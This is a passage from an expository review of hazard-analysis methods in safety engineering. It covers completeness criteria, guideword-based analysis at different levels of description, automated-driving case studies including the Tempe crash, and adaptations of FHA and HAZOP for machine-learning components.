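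In database terms, this is a *partial-closed world assumption*, which treats some parts of the subject as closed and the rest as open. Ladkin therefore does not dispute the second premise, and concedes that nobody can show a hazard list to be complete without qualification. A team also cannot tell when it has finished describing what the criterion leaves out. *What is System Safety?* says that analysts can sometimes tell whether they have found every hazard, but must always stay open to the possibility that they have missed something important.

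The criterion itself has a smaller gap. According to the 2005 article, somebody still has to list all the hazards that the vocabulary can express, and Ladkin's group used HAZOP for that. This is easier than a normal HAZOP because the vocabulary is fixed and written down, but people still have to judge which situations are dangerous.

### Is relative completeness worth having?

Rae (2016), another participant in the exchange, thinks FHA is reasonably good at anticipating dangers that a model would leave out, at least for systems that fit naturally into a list of functions. He calls it "awful" at internal completeness, partly because its output is very hard to review. A reviewer can easily see that every cell in a grid is filled, but would have to redo much of the analysis to tell whether the entries are right.

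Rae also objects to Ladkin's remedy. He argues that the more effort engineers put into making a model of the world that they can analyse, the less it resembles the world and the more likely the real dangers are to be outside it. He wants evidence that companies using a method design better systems, not only that the method has some narrow property. Ladkin answers that he is addressing people who regularly carry out commercial hazard analyses and want to improve them. In his experience, most of them consider relative completeness important, and he adds that a team can demonstrate relative completeness to outsiders such as assessors. In an earlier message, Ladkin points out that formal methods, which critics had called impractical for thirty years, now allow firms to deliver software demonstrably free of run-time errors.

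That success is an example of relative completeness, because software can be free of all run-time errors, a well-defined class of fault, and still do something dangerous. It also does not provide the evidence of better designs that Rae demands. However, Rae describes his view of FHA as opinion and experience, and he offers no measurements of the trade-off he describes.

Bennett (2016) says that it may be hard to prove a hazard list is complete, but that engineers only have to make their best efforts. *Functional Hazard Assessment*, guidance from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, recommends verification, validation and process assurance to help ensure that the process is correct and complete. An auditor can check that a team took every required step, but the team may still have missed a hazard.

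Relative completeness gives an assessor more information than best efforts do, as long as the team states the criterion and what it excludes. If the team doesn't state these, readers may take the list for a complete account of the dangers. Leveson describes experiments in which people who worked from an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people who had none. One of the researchers, Fischhoff, used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the faults that could combine to cause it. He found an effect he called "out of sight, out of mind", in which both novices and experts failed to consider what the diagrams left out, although the experts could be expected to know about it.

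### Completeness between levels

Engineers often make several lists for one system, such as a list of hazards for a whole car and a list of failures for its parts. Each can be complete by its own criterion without matching the other. An assessor can compare them by checking that the causes of every car hazard appear in the list of part failures, and that every part failure either leads to a listed hazard or has a recorded reason for being harmless.

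The lane-centring study for NHTSA worked from malfunctions to its five vehicle-level hazards. A plainly dangerous malfunction that matched none of the five would have revealed a gap in the list of hazards.

The downward check has a mathematical version. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) divides goals into subgoals and treats hazards as obstacles to safety goals. A set of subgoals is sufficient if achieving all of them guarantees the goal above. In one example, the goal is to send out an ambulance within three minutes of an emergency call, and the ambulance must be able to reach the scene within eleven minutes. The subgoals are to file the incident, allocate an ambulance and get it moving. Engineers have to prove that these subgoals are sufficient. The proof would fail if the allocation subgoal did not mention distance, because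 the dispatcher could then send an ambulance from the far side of the city.

Ladkin's group used a similar method to verify a mobile-phone protocol. They started with a simple queue, in which messages come out in the order they went in. Computer science students learn this in their first semester. The group added detail in small steps until they reached the real design, and a colleague proved, in about 100 pages, that each version was faithful to the one before. They then had to check completeness only for the queue. Ladkin admits that other systems may not be so easy. A car has no top-level description as simple and as obviously right as a queue, so the proofs would leave open the hardest question, which is whether the top level is complete.

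Most projects connect their levels less formally, often with fault trees. *What is System Safety?* gives the example of a pressure tank with two relief vents, one controlled by a computer and one opened by a person. Both depend on the same pressure sensor, so if it reads too low, neither vent opens. An analyst could list every part correctly and still overlook this shared dependence. According to the chapter, fault tree analysis also has no technical test for whether a proposed cause is real, so analysts must rely on intuition and experience.

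Checking in both directions also cannot find a hazard that is missing from both lists. If the hazard list for a robotaxi omits blocking a fire engine, the downward check has no such entry to trace. The upward check may also miss it, because the robotaxi can block the road while every part works as specified.

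## What each level of description shows and hides

A team that describes a robotaxi part by part can miss the hazard of it blocking a fire engine, because this can happen without any part failing. The team is more likely to find that hazard if it describes only how the robotaxi behaves in traffic, but that description doesn't include the part that needs changing.

### The argument from wording

The argument that wording limits a hazard list has four steps:

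1. Assessors apply guidewords to the words of a function statement.
2. If those words cannot express a deviation, no guideword prompts the assessors to consider it.
3. Assessors list only the deviations that a guideword prompts them to consider.
4. Therefore the level of the function statement limits which hazards they find.

A German project shows how closely the errors found with guidewords depend on the wording of a function. Its engineers developed an unmanned lorry that drives slowly along the hard shoulder of a motorway behind a maintenance vehicle, to protect road workers from traffic. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik and colleagues divided the lorry's driving into functions such as "perceive objects" and "plan trajectory", and combined each guideword with a property of the function. The properties of a perceived object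 included its position, size and speed. Combining "too large" with size describes a detector that reports an object as bigger than it is. With only those three properties, no combination describes a detector that gets a person's position, size and speed right but labels them a bicycle, unless someone first adds "type of object" to the properties.

If a system's definition leaves something out, the safety analysis can miss a related hazard. Werling, Faller and colleagues give potholes as an example in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), which describes the safety work behind a BMW automated driving system. They explain that under ISO 26262, assessors consider potholes only if the system's definition includes a relevant requirement, such as adapting speed to the road surface. Without one, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and nobody derives a safety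 requirement to prevent it.

A vague enough statement avoids this problem in principle. "Drives the car wrongly" covers every dangerous thing a car could do, including those involving potholes. But a team that reads it may think of swerving and never consider potholes. According to *Efficient Identification of Safety Goals in the Automotive E/E Domain*, the analysis becomes too conservative if engineers describe driving situations and hazards too generally, but the list of cases becomes almost infinite if they describe them in too much detail.

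### What experts add

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that assessors list only the hazards a guideword prompts, because experts also use knowledge that the function statement leaves out.

Stolte and colleagues analysed the same lorry in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, relying on the judgement of engineers from companies and universities. One function in their table is just "Brake". That word doesn't distinguish between braking with and without a working anti-lock function, but the engineers knew how the project planned to build the brakes, so they listed unwanted braking separately for each case. They gave unwanted braking without the anti-lock function level D, because nobody can steer the lorry if the wheels lock, and unwanted braking with it level C.

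The same engineers also overlooked things. They added the safety goal for the anti-lock function only in a later round, although it was closely related to an existing one. They needed several rounds to extract the functions from the project's description, because they had missed some and defined others in contradictory ways. Before the project started, a group of experts underestimated how much work the operator's controls and display would take. The analysis then revealed that if the display showed the wrong operating mode, the lorry might unexpectedly set off after its leader, enter a slip road and drift into motorway traffic. Stolte and colleagues warn that a team using only expert knowledge might miss scenarios and build an unsafe system.

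In Fischhoff's fault-tree experiments, even experts also overlooked what the diagrams omitted. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the level of the function statement determines which questions the method raises, while anything beyond those questions depends on who takes part in the analysis. A reviewer can check whether the team answered the questions, but has no similar way to check what the experts happened to remember.

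### Experiments that vary the description

A few experiments have tested how much a description affects what people find. In *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases* (2014), Stålhane and Sindre had people without safety expertise look for hazards in a simple control system, working from either system diagrams or *use cases*, which are step-by-step written accounts of how somebody uses a system. The diagrams were better for finding hazards in peripheral equipment, but the use cases were as good or better for every other kind of hazard. They conclude that it also matters how the analyst's attention is drawn to the information, since this can lead people to notice some hazards and ignore others.

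Vilela (2020) reused other researchers' material, a train control system, in *An Empirical Evaluation about Using Models to Improve Preliminary Safety Analysis*. Twelve third-year computer engineering students studied one task, in which an operator sets or changes a train's schedule. Six, chosen at random, received the task as a use case, and the other six received it as a process diagram, with boxes and arrows for each person's actions. Both groups also had a diagram of the whole system. They had two hours to list accidents, the hazards that could lead to them, and the causes of those hazards.

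On average, the process-diagram group found 69 per cent more hazards and 51 per cent more causes, and took about four minutes longer. The groups were small and none of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.19 for hazards), so they could easily be due to chance. The result also conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which text did at least as well for most hazards, although the two experiments used different kinds of diagram.

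Some of the students listed accidents unrelated to scheduling, such as collisions with wild animals, broken rails and fuel leaks. This is further evidence that people think beyond the function they are given. Vilela counted only accidents related to the function when comparing the groups, which is reasonable in an experiment about scheduling, but a project team that did the same would discard real dangers to trains.

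An earlier experiment came closer to comparing levels. In *Assessment of Hazard Identification Methods for the Automotive Domain* (2006), Törner, Johannessen and Öhman tested two methods on an electrical steering column lock, which stops thieves from steering a parked car. One method applied generic failure modes, such as a function that operates when it should not, to the system. The other, from the European Space Agency, started from generic low-level hazards. *On Hazard Identification in the Automotive Domain*, a thesis that includes the same experiment, explains that its failure-mode method concentrates on actuators, the parts that move something, because they are what affect the car's surroundings and because engineers know little about the rest of the design early in a project.

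Törner and colleagues supplemented their experiment with interviews and questionnaires. They found that both methods worked, but the failure-mode method was faster and easier to use, and both differences were statistically significant. These advantages are a good reason to start at the system level when time is short, but they are weaker evidence about missed hazards, because analysts can finish sooner if a method leads them to ask fewer questions.

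A direct test of the argument from wording would give similar teams the same function, worded at one of two levels for each team, and count the hazards each team found. The two train experiments counted hazards, but they varied the notation rather than the level. The steering-lock result came from a comparison of levels, but it concerned time and ease of use.

### Malfunctions and deviations

Without such a test, the best case for a high level of description is mathematical. Graubohm and colleagues make it in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, using three sets:

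- M, the malfunctions that can occur inside a vehicle;
- D, the deviations from its desired motion that somebody outside could observe;
- S, the scenes in which it drives.

An analyst who starts from malfunctions considers each one in every scene. An analyst who starts from deviations does the same with those. The sets of cases they have to examine are

P_M = M × S and P_D = D × S

with |M| × |S| and |D| × |S| members. Different malfunctions often produce the same motion, so M is larger than D, and P_M is larger than P_D.

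In one of their examples, a car follows its lane while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The deviation is an unwanted turn across the centre line. At least nine malfunctions could cause it:

- inaccurate lane detection;
- an inaccurate position on the map;
- a badly planned target position or path;
- errors in following the path;
- an inaccurate estimate of the car's own motion;
- wrong acceleration or brake signals at a wheel;
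- wrong steering signals;
- faulty operation of the steering, brakes or drive;
- defects in the wheels or actuators.

Starting from malfunctions, the analyst examines the same head-on crash nine times. Starting from deviations, the analyst examines it once.

This saving would be worth little if it came at the cost of missed hazards. Graubohm and colleagues say that it doesn't, at least for highly automated vehicles. If f gives the hazards that analysts find in a set of cases, then

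f(P_M) ⊆ f(P_D)

so every hazard found by starting from malfunctions is also found by starting from deviations. They present this as a finding and do not prove it, but the reasoning is short. Let g(m) be the deviation that a malfunction m causes, and suppose m is hazardous in a scene s. If the malfunction can hurt people only through the way the car moves, then the deviation g(m) is hazardous in s too. Since g(m) belongs to D, the pair (g(m), s) belongs to P_D, and the analyst who starts from deviations will examine it.

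The condition about motion excludes some hazards. A failed brake lamp doesn't change the car's motion, so an analyst who considers only motion has to find that hazard another way.

The result also requires D to contain every deviation that a malfunction could cause. In principle, D includes any motion the vehicle can physically make, but Graubohm and colleagues use six main kinds of deviation: acceleration, braking or a change of direction that is missing when needed, and the same three when improper. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car could avoid her by braking or by swerving. If the brakes fail, the car swerves, and if the steering fails, it brakes. A single electrical fault that disables both would kill her. An analyst who lists that fault as a malfunction would find the hazard, but one who considers the six deviations one at a time could miss it. Considering them in pairs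 would help, though it would require up to 15 more entries for each scene.

### Deviations without a malfunction

D can also contain deviations that no single malfunction causes, which in the notation is g(M) ⊆ D. For example, if the lane detection and the map position are each off by 20 centimetres in the same direction, neither error might matter alone, but together they could take the car over the line. A deviation can also occur when nothing is broken, as when a car passes a parked van at a speed its designers chose and a pedestrian steps out from behind it. A list of single malfunctions leaves out both cases, but an analyst can cover them by asking what happens if the car drifts or fails to slow down, whatever the reason.

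Graubohm and colleagues tried their method on a scenario in which a pedestrian walks out from behind an obstruction, for a project building four driverless vehicles for city traffic. They first wrote that the vehicle should slow down as the pedestrian crosses the neighbouring lane. When the pedestrian stops at the centre line, the vehicle should move to the far side of its own lane and pass slowly.

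The experts then considered five deviations: failing to adjust speed, failing to move over, accelerating, braking hard and changing direction. They found three hazardous scenarios for the pedestrian, in which the vehicle failed to slow down, accelerated or turned towards them, and two for the passengers, in which it braked hard or turned into something at the roadside. The results do not include failing to move over, although the vehicle would then pass closer to the pedestrian than its designers wanted. They also omit a crash from behind after hard braking, because the scene has no following vehicle. Although the deviations were general, the experts' judgement and the contents of the scene still limited which scenarios they found.

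The method depends on a correct description of the desired behaviour. In other scenarios, the team counted clear breaches of traffic law, such as ignoring a stop sign, as hazards. Developers who described the desired behaviour as "roll through when the junction is clear" would not list ignoring a stop sign as a hazard.

### Generated cases and an expert's table

Two hazard analyses of the unmanned lorry produced a very long list and a short one. Bagschik and colleagues used a database to combine malfunctions, scenes and operating modes automatically, while Stolte and colleagues worked through the hazards in group meetings. Both analyses started from functions and malfunctions.

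| | Bagschik and colleagues | Stolte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Automatic combination, then expert judgement | Expert judgement throughout |
| Driving situations | 145 scenes | 14 scenarios |
| Cases | 21,312, cut to 1,462 by filtering | 59 rows |
| Outcome | 750 cases judged hazardous | 17 safety goals, with 14 rows marked "No Hazard" |

The database contained many impossible or pointless cases, such as failing to recognise an object where there was no object. The filter removed those. It also removed 3,744 cases in which more than one thing had gone wrong at once, because ISO 26262 considers single failures. A malfunction that matters only outside the lorry's intended operating conditions would therefore disappear from the list. (Graubohm and colleagues give 750 as the number of cases left after filtering, but in the original table that is the number the experts then judged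 hazardous.)

Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge that several of the 750 cases led to the same hazard with the same rating. For example, the width of the hard shoulder did not affect how the lorry accelerated. Graubohm and colleagues later found that their six kinds of deviation covered all 37 of the lorry's malfunctions. Combining those six with the same scenes and modes would have produced roughly 3,500 cases before filtering, about a sixth as many as the 37 malfunctions produced.

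The experts' list was much shorter but not obviously worse. Both the list and the database include a lorry that fails to stop for a person on the hard shoulder. The database classes this case as hazardous, but the experts rated it below level A because the lorry moves so slowly that people can step out of its way.

The comparison doesn't show which method missed more hazards. Bagschik and colleagues planned to check their hazards against an expert team's, and said they knew of no measure of completeness. The later expert analysis doesn't include such a check, so the extra cases may have led to new hazards or only to more work.

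The level of detail also changed the ratings. Bagschik and colleagues kept their scenes coarse, marking the weather and the road's width and curvature, for example, only as "valid" or "invalid". They warned that a very detailed scene is less probable, so it receives a lower exposure rating and may end up with a lower safety level. A person on the hard shoulder is a fairly ordinary scene, but it becomes rare once the description adds a left-hand bend, fog and dusk. A team could therefore make any danger look negligible by splitting it into enough detailed scenes.

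Finer divisions can also be justified. The lorry's experts first set one safety goal about crossing the markings of the hard shoulder, with a high rating for every part involved. They then separated steering within the lorry's normal limits from steering beyond them. A sharp turn takes the lorry into traffic before anyone can react, so the goal of preventing sharp turns kept level D. Other drivers have more time to avoid a slow drift, so the goal of preventing drift fell to level B. The team also added a requirement to limit the steering angle, so the change went beyond wording.

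### Finding the cause

High-level analysis does not show engineers what to repair, a weakness Graubohm and colleagues accept. An engineer who reads "the car turns into oncoming traffic" does not know whether to replace a wheel sensor or retrain the lane detector, because the nine malfunctions behind the turn need different repairs. An analysis that starts from malfunctions records which function each hazard came from, but if the analysis starts from deviations instead, engineers have to establish those links afterwards.

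Engineers can sometimes reduce a hazard before they know its cause. The lorry's steering limit prevents a sharp turn whether the fault lies in the camera, the planning software or a steering signal, provided the limiter itself works. Werling and colleagues describe a similar limit for ordinary lane-keeping systems, and building it requires no complex perception software. However, a gentle drift stays within the limit, so the limiter does not stop it. The driver of an ordinary car can usually correct the drift, but a car without an attentive driver needs better perception or control. Engineers then need the low-level analysis to decide which part to improve.

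### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car was a modified Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

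Fortune (2019) quotes an earlier report on the crash, which found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to a longer quotation in Streetsblog (2019), the system did not class the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. It kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and could not predict where she was going.

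At the component level, a team might word the function as "classify objects and predict their paths". The guideword "intermittent" suggests a classification that keeps changing, and a team that traced the effects could have found the problem with path prediction. If the function were instead worded as "recognise pedestrians at crossings", failing to recognise a pedestrian elsewhere would be consistent with it, and the team would be much less likely to find that failure using guidewords. The investigators' findings do not include how Uber worded its functions, so the crash illustrates what such a wording could hide but isn't evidence that a wording caused the omission.

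At the vehicle level, the deviation is a missing reduction in speed. Combining it with a scene in which somebody crosses the road away from a crossing produces the hazard immediately, however the software classifies the person. But a team that assumes people cross only at crossings will leave that scene out at either level, so stating the function more abstractly will not help. The scene was a fairly ordinary one. Graubohm and colleagues note that their pedestrian scenario matches the ability to detect and respond to pedestrians in the road away from junctions and crossings, which appears in a 2018 safety report by Waymo, another developer of driverless cars.

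Even with the right scene, a vehicle-level entry would not have identified the several things Uber needed to fix. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking was specified to handle. The design blocked emergency braking meant to lessen the impact and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. An analysis limited to departures from the specification could easily miss these choices because they were part of the design.

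The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB judged that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own system was driving. Like the lorry's steering limit, these systems can help even if no one knows in advance why the main system will fail.

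### Hazards first, causes later

Werling and colleagues describe a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver can look away from the road but must take over when asked. BMW's engineers worked in stages. They first identified hazards only at the level of the whole vehicle, deliberately ignoring causes. A programming error, a flipped bit in the hardware, a misclassified object or an error in a motion estimate could each make the car brake for no reason. Werling and colleagues explain that for most dangerous behaviour in such a system, nobody can rule out any of these kinds of cause, so separating them early brings no benefit.

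They also left out conditions that make dangerous behaviour more likely without changing its consequences, which makes the number of scenarios manageable. Rain, for example, can weaken the brakes and interfere with the sensors, but they argue that it does not affect the consequences of braking too little. However, analysts have to check this for each kind of behaviour. If a car brakes for no reason on a wet road, the driver behind needs more distance to stop, so rain does affect the consequences.

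For each dangerous behaviour, the team could accept the risk, change what the product does or write a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, such as avoiding a collision in a given scenario. Engineers returned to causes at the next stage, when they designed the system and divided the requirements among its parts. They listed the expected shortcomings of the algorithms, mostly in perception, and later used data and simulation to estimate whether the remaining risk was below a numerical limit. They handled ordinary hardware and software faults with the methods of ISO 26262.

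BMW used this framework to develop and release a product, which is good evidence that engineers can work this way, at least for a car confined to traffic jams. Werling and colleagues do not report a comparison with starting from components, so the release does not show that the framework finds more hazards. They say they know of no approach that can be said to find every hazard, and they recommend combining systematic methods with data from the road. Their approach can deal with a pothole even if nobody has written a requirement about road surfaces, because a missing requirement is one of the causes they set aside at first, but somebody still has to include a damaged road in the scenarios.

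## Functional hazard analysis of learned components

If assessors identify hazards before causes, they can in principle begin an FHA without knowing which functions are learned. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, looked for cases where this is not possible. They worked for the US Navy, which expected to deploy weapons with learned components and had no guidance on analysing their safety.

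### Two robots and a mission planner

The researchers invented a system to analyse, basing its parts on real military research. Two pickup trucks each carry a robot part of the way to a person who is expecting two packages. The robots walk the rest of the way, following satellite-navigation waypoints from a mission planner. Near the recipient, a neural network takes over navigation and looks for that person's side profile. The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. The robots must also arrive together, because the recipient will not wait for a second delivery and a late robot might hand its package to somebody else.

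Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military safety standard, engineers rate how severe the consequences could be if a software function fails. They also give the software a control category, from 1 for software that acts autonomously to 4 for software that only influences a decision. The two ratings together determine how much checking the software needs. If a failure could be catastrophic, software in category 1 or 2 needs the most checking, and software in category 3, which has independent safeguards, needs somewhat less.

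Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in FHA's ability to identify which functions matter for safety. FHA's ratings don't depend on how engineers build a function. A package delivered to the wrong person is equally dangerous whether a neural network or a list of rules selected the recipient.

This finding is reliable because it follows almost directly from the definitions of the two ratings, but it concerns only the ranking of functions already on the list. It does not show whether a team would list every function or think of every way each one could go wrong. An invented system cannot show this, because the same people designed the robots, wrote the functions and decided what counted as an accident. They treated package theft, normally a security matter, as a safety concern so that they could study the network that avoids thieves. They were still building the software when they published, so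 they had no record of unexpected behaviour to compare with their analysis.

The ratings can also change with the wording of the function. If the function is "recognise the recipient", assessors will ask what happens when the robot picks a stranger, and will rate the result as catastrophic. But a stranger with a similar profile counts as a correct match if the function is "match side profiles to the training images". The researchers' scenario includes several such strangers.

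### Does the function need to be learned?

The Navy's difficulty begins after the FHA, when engineers have to analyse the code of the most critical software, including testing the conditions behind each decision. The behaviour of a trained network comes from its numerical weights, which engineers cannot analyse in this way. Nagy and Sivapragasam think engineers probably could not complete the required checks for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe. They therefore recommend giving such functions less control, and added three columns to the FHA table to encourage this.

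In the first column, the team records whether the function is an "AI type". The function scores a point for each of these statements that is true:

- Its developers built it from approximations, such as simulations or synthetic images, and not from an equation that accurately describes the physics.
- Its developers built it from a sample of the cases it could meet, and not from all of them.

A function qualifies if it scores at least one point. The network that looks for the recipient would score two, because its developers trained it on synthetic profiles and could not include every person and background. A function that multiplies speed by time would score none. The test concerns how developers arrived at the function, so even a straight line fitted through sample points qualifies. The researchers argue that nobody would need to fit a line if the chart already showed every point that could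 occur. Read literally, the test also covers conventional software that engineers have tuned on simulations. That may be useful, since such software can also fail in conditions nobody simulated.

In the second column, the team records whether the function needs to be learned at all. Engineers might be able to write ordinary code for it, perhaps by dividing the cases into smaller groups. In the third, the team justifies the function's autonomy by considering whether a person or conventional equipment could check its decisions. If neither can, the team has to document the function's weaknesses, the source of its training data and whether outsiders will review that data.

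These columns are more likely to change the design than to change the hazard list. Asking a person to confirm the recipient's identity would make the robot safer, but "package given to the wrong person" belongs on the list with or without that check. The check would also add a new function, "confirm the recipient's identity", which needs its own row.

### Questions about data

After the FHA, engineers carry out a subsystem hazard analysis, looking inside each part for ways it could contribute to a hazard. For example, they can read ordinary code to find out how it will respond to a corrupted message. Reading the code is not enough for a learned component, because its response depends on its training data.

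Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore added questions about data. For each message or database command that reaches a learned component, engineers ask whether corruption would create variations that the component must be trained on. If so, they ask how much more data this requires, whether they can obtain it, and whether it would represent real corruption well enough. They also record whether the training data comes from one source or several, because training inputs have to match those in use.

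The researchers tried these questions on a part of the mission planner that sorts situations into five classes using 17 attributes. They had 15,000 training samples. If any of the attributes could be missing, there would be 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible patterns of missing data, almost nine times the number of samples. The developers could not have included every pattern, so they would have to decide which ones mattered. An assessor who knew only that the function was "select the right class" would have no reason to ask how they decided.

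### Levels below the function

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extended the idea in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their method, HILLS, adds two levels below the ordinary analysis of a system. One covers the steps people take to develop a learned component, and the other covers the inside of the trained model. They demonstrated HILLS on an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find a dock.

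| Level | What the analysts study | Deviation | Result | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from the camera | No action | Erratic path | Acoustic guidance as a backup |
| Learning lifecycle | Labelling of images | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Check the labels |
| Inside the model | Extraction of visual features | Wrong extraction | Lost image information | Change the layer that condenses the image |

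Analysts at the system level can list "misclassification" as a cause of a crash. But their table has no row for the person who labelled the training images or for an attacker who tampers with the training data, so they would not find wrong labels or tampering by working through the rows. Qi and colleagues added guidewords for such cases, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label.

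Qi and colleagues call a wrong label a "latent hazard" because it cannot hurt anyone until the robot acts on what it has learned. On the usual definition, the label is a cause, and the hazard it leads to, such as an erratic path, is already on the system-level list. The extra levels mainly help engineers choose a repair. For example, an acoustic backup may keep the robot on course, but it will not correct the labels.

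Qi and colleagues connect the levels by looking for matching guidewords. For example, "no localisation" at a lower level might explain "no action" at the system level. They acknowledge that experts choose guidewords subjectively, so this works only when different experts happen to choose the same word. The boundaries between levels are also open to judgement. The researchers put localisation, which the robot does while swimming, at the same level as labelling, which people do beforehand.

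Under one proposed stopping rule, a team can skip analyzing the inside of the model if it has found and dealt with every hazard at the higher levels. This rule is weak because the team cannot know that it has found every hazard.

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, published by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, uses a different set of levels. The top level is the platform, such as a self-driving car. The middle level is the architecture that connects the car's software, including checks that the sensors are working and the planned route makes sense. The bottom level is a single computation, such as planning the route. The document gives objectives for each level but does not prescribe a method for finding hazards. Assessors can still use the objectives to notice dangers that a description of the car leaves out.

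For example, one objective for the platform is to define acceptably safe behaviour. A team could do this well without considering that the car may meet scenes unlike its training data. An objective for the computation covers such scenes, and another for the architecture requires the system to tolerate them. The team therefore needs a way to detect an unfamiliar scene and a way to respond safely, and different parts of the system may handle each.

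The Club also notes that the people labelling images may disagree about whether someone walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If they do, the network learns from contradictory examples.

According to the Club, training data contains the requirements for a learned component only implicitly, so nobody can review them as they would a written specification. Testers can partly compensate by choosing images on both sides of the requirement. For a pedestrian detector, they can include images that definitely contain pedestrians, images that might, and images that definitely do not. Several projects have used the objectives, but the Club says the justification for them is still more theoretical than practical.

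### Ways for an output to be wrong

Assessors can also stay at the level of the function and examine its output more closely. Carmakers often use a handbook from American and German industry groups that lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adds an eighth, a function that happens too early. It also separates continuous outputs, such as a distance, from categorical ones, such as a type of road sign.

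They tested the extended list on a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Its sign reader has two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to where the limit begins. Considering the outputs separately shows that the sign reader could report the correct limit but overestimate the distance, so that the car slows down too late. An assessor who worked from "recognise speed-limit signs" could easily miss this, since the car has recognised the sign.

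Treating an output as a category can also hide the difference between high and low errors. Campean and colleagues treat the speed limit this way, so "excessive" does not apply to it and any wrong limit is an incorrect value. But reading 30 as 60 makes the car speed, whereas reading 60 as 30 makes it brake sharply in front of other traffic. Drivers have complained about both behaviours, with missed signs causing the speeding. A team using the list would have to remember to consider high and low errors separately. The researchers call their case study a preliminary validation, and they did not compare the results with those of a team using the original seven types.

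*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP for software that interprets camera and radar data. This software produces a model of the car's surroundings. The driving software has nothing else to check the model against and must treat it as true, so a serious error in the model is dangerous even if the driving software works perfectly.

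The researchers, from the University of York, reinterpreted the usual guidewords for this purpose. "As well as" now means detecting something that is not there, as when a Tesla displayed a cloud as a lorry crossing the road. "Other than" means misclassifying an object, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. A car that slows for the moon could be hit from behind. An analyst at the vehicle level would probably list unnecessary braking, but could not tell from that entry that the network needs to distinguish the moon from a traffic light.

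They also added "intermittent", for an object that appears in some images and not in others, or whose class keeps changing. In the Tempe crash, a changing class was more dangerous than it sounds, because Uber's software discarded the record of the woman's earlier movement each time it reclassified her. An assessor who did not know that could easily underrate the deviation. (Molloy and McDermid say that the software identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, which the NTSB's findings contradict.)

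They chose a middle level of description, between what the car can do, such as following a lane, and the processing this requires, such as estimating the curve of the road. One entry covers software that underestimates how sharply the road bends. The sideways acceleration of a car in a bend is

a = v²/r

where v is its speed and r is the radius of the bend. International rules limit this acceleration to 3 metres per second squared in normal automated steering. If the software thinks the radius is 300 metres, it can allow a speed of 30 metres per second. If the radius is really 200 metres, the acceleration will be 4.5 metres per second squared, and the car may leave its lane.

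Molloy and McDermid's tables also show that analysts can fill in a row wrongly. In the cruise control table, overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead makes the car get too close. In the emergency braking table, the same error makes the car brake too early. The second entry must be wrong, because a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle will brake too late. The guidewords prompted the analysts to consider this error in both cases, but did not help them work out its effect.

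The researchers considered one type of sensor at a time and left failures that affect several sensors at once to future work. They suggest the industry could build standard hazard lists for common capabilities, as aviation has, and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380, for instance, has steerable landing-gear wheels, so its engineers have to consider landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way.

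### Accurate outputs that cause harm

All these guidewords prompt assessors to look for errors, but a learned component can contribute to a hazard even when its output is accurate. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) separate accuracy from safety by comparing an output with three limits, one each for accuracy, meeting the requirement and keeping the system safe.

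Suppose a car's software estimates the distance to the edge of its lane. Engineers call an estimate accurate if it is within 10 cm, and the requirement allows an error of up to 20 cm. But in a narrow lane, the car may cross the line if the software overestimates the distance by more than 5 cm. Underestimates are harmless in this example.

| Estimate | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
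| 3 cm too far | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 cm too far | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 cm too near | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 cm too far | No | Yes | No |
| 25 cm too far | No | No | No |

An assessor who asks only how the component could fail to meet its requirement will find the last case but miss two other dangerous ones.

Smith and colleagues divide dangerous outputs into four groups, according to whether they are accurate and whether developers would expect them from earlier testing. For example, an output can be both expected and accurate when workers at roadworks have removed the old lane markings but left traces. The software measures the distance to the traces correctly, and the car follows a lane that no longer exists. This output fulfils the function "report the distance to lane markings", but it is an error if the function is "report the distance to the edge of the lane in use". With the second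 wording, an ordinary guideword such as "other than" could lead assessors to the error.

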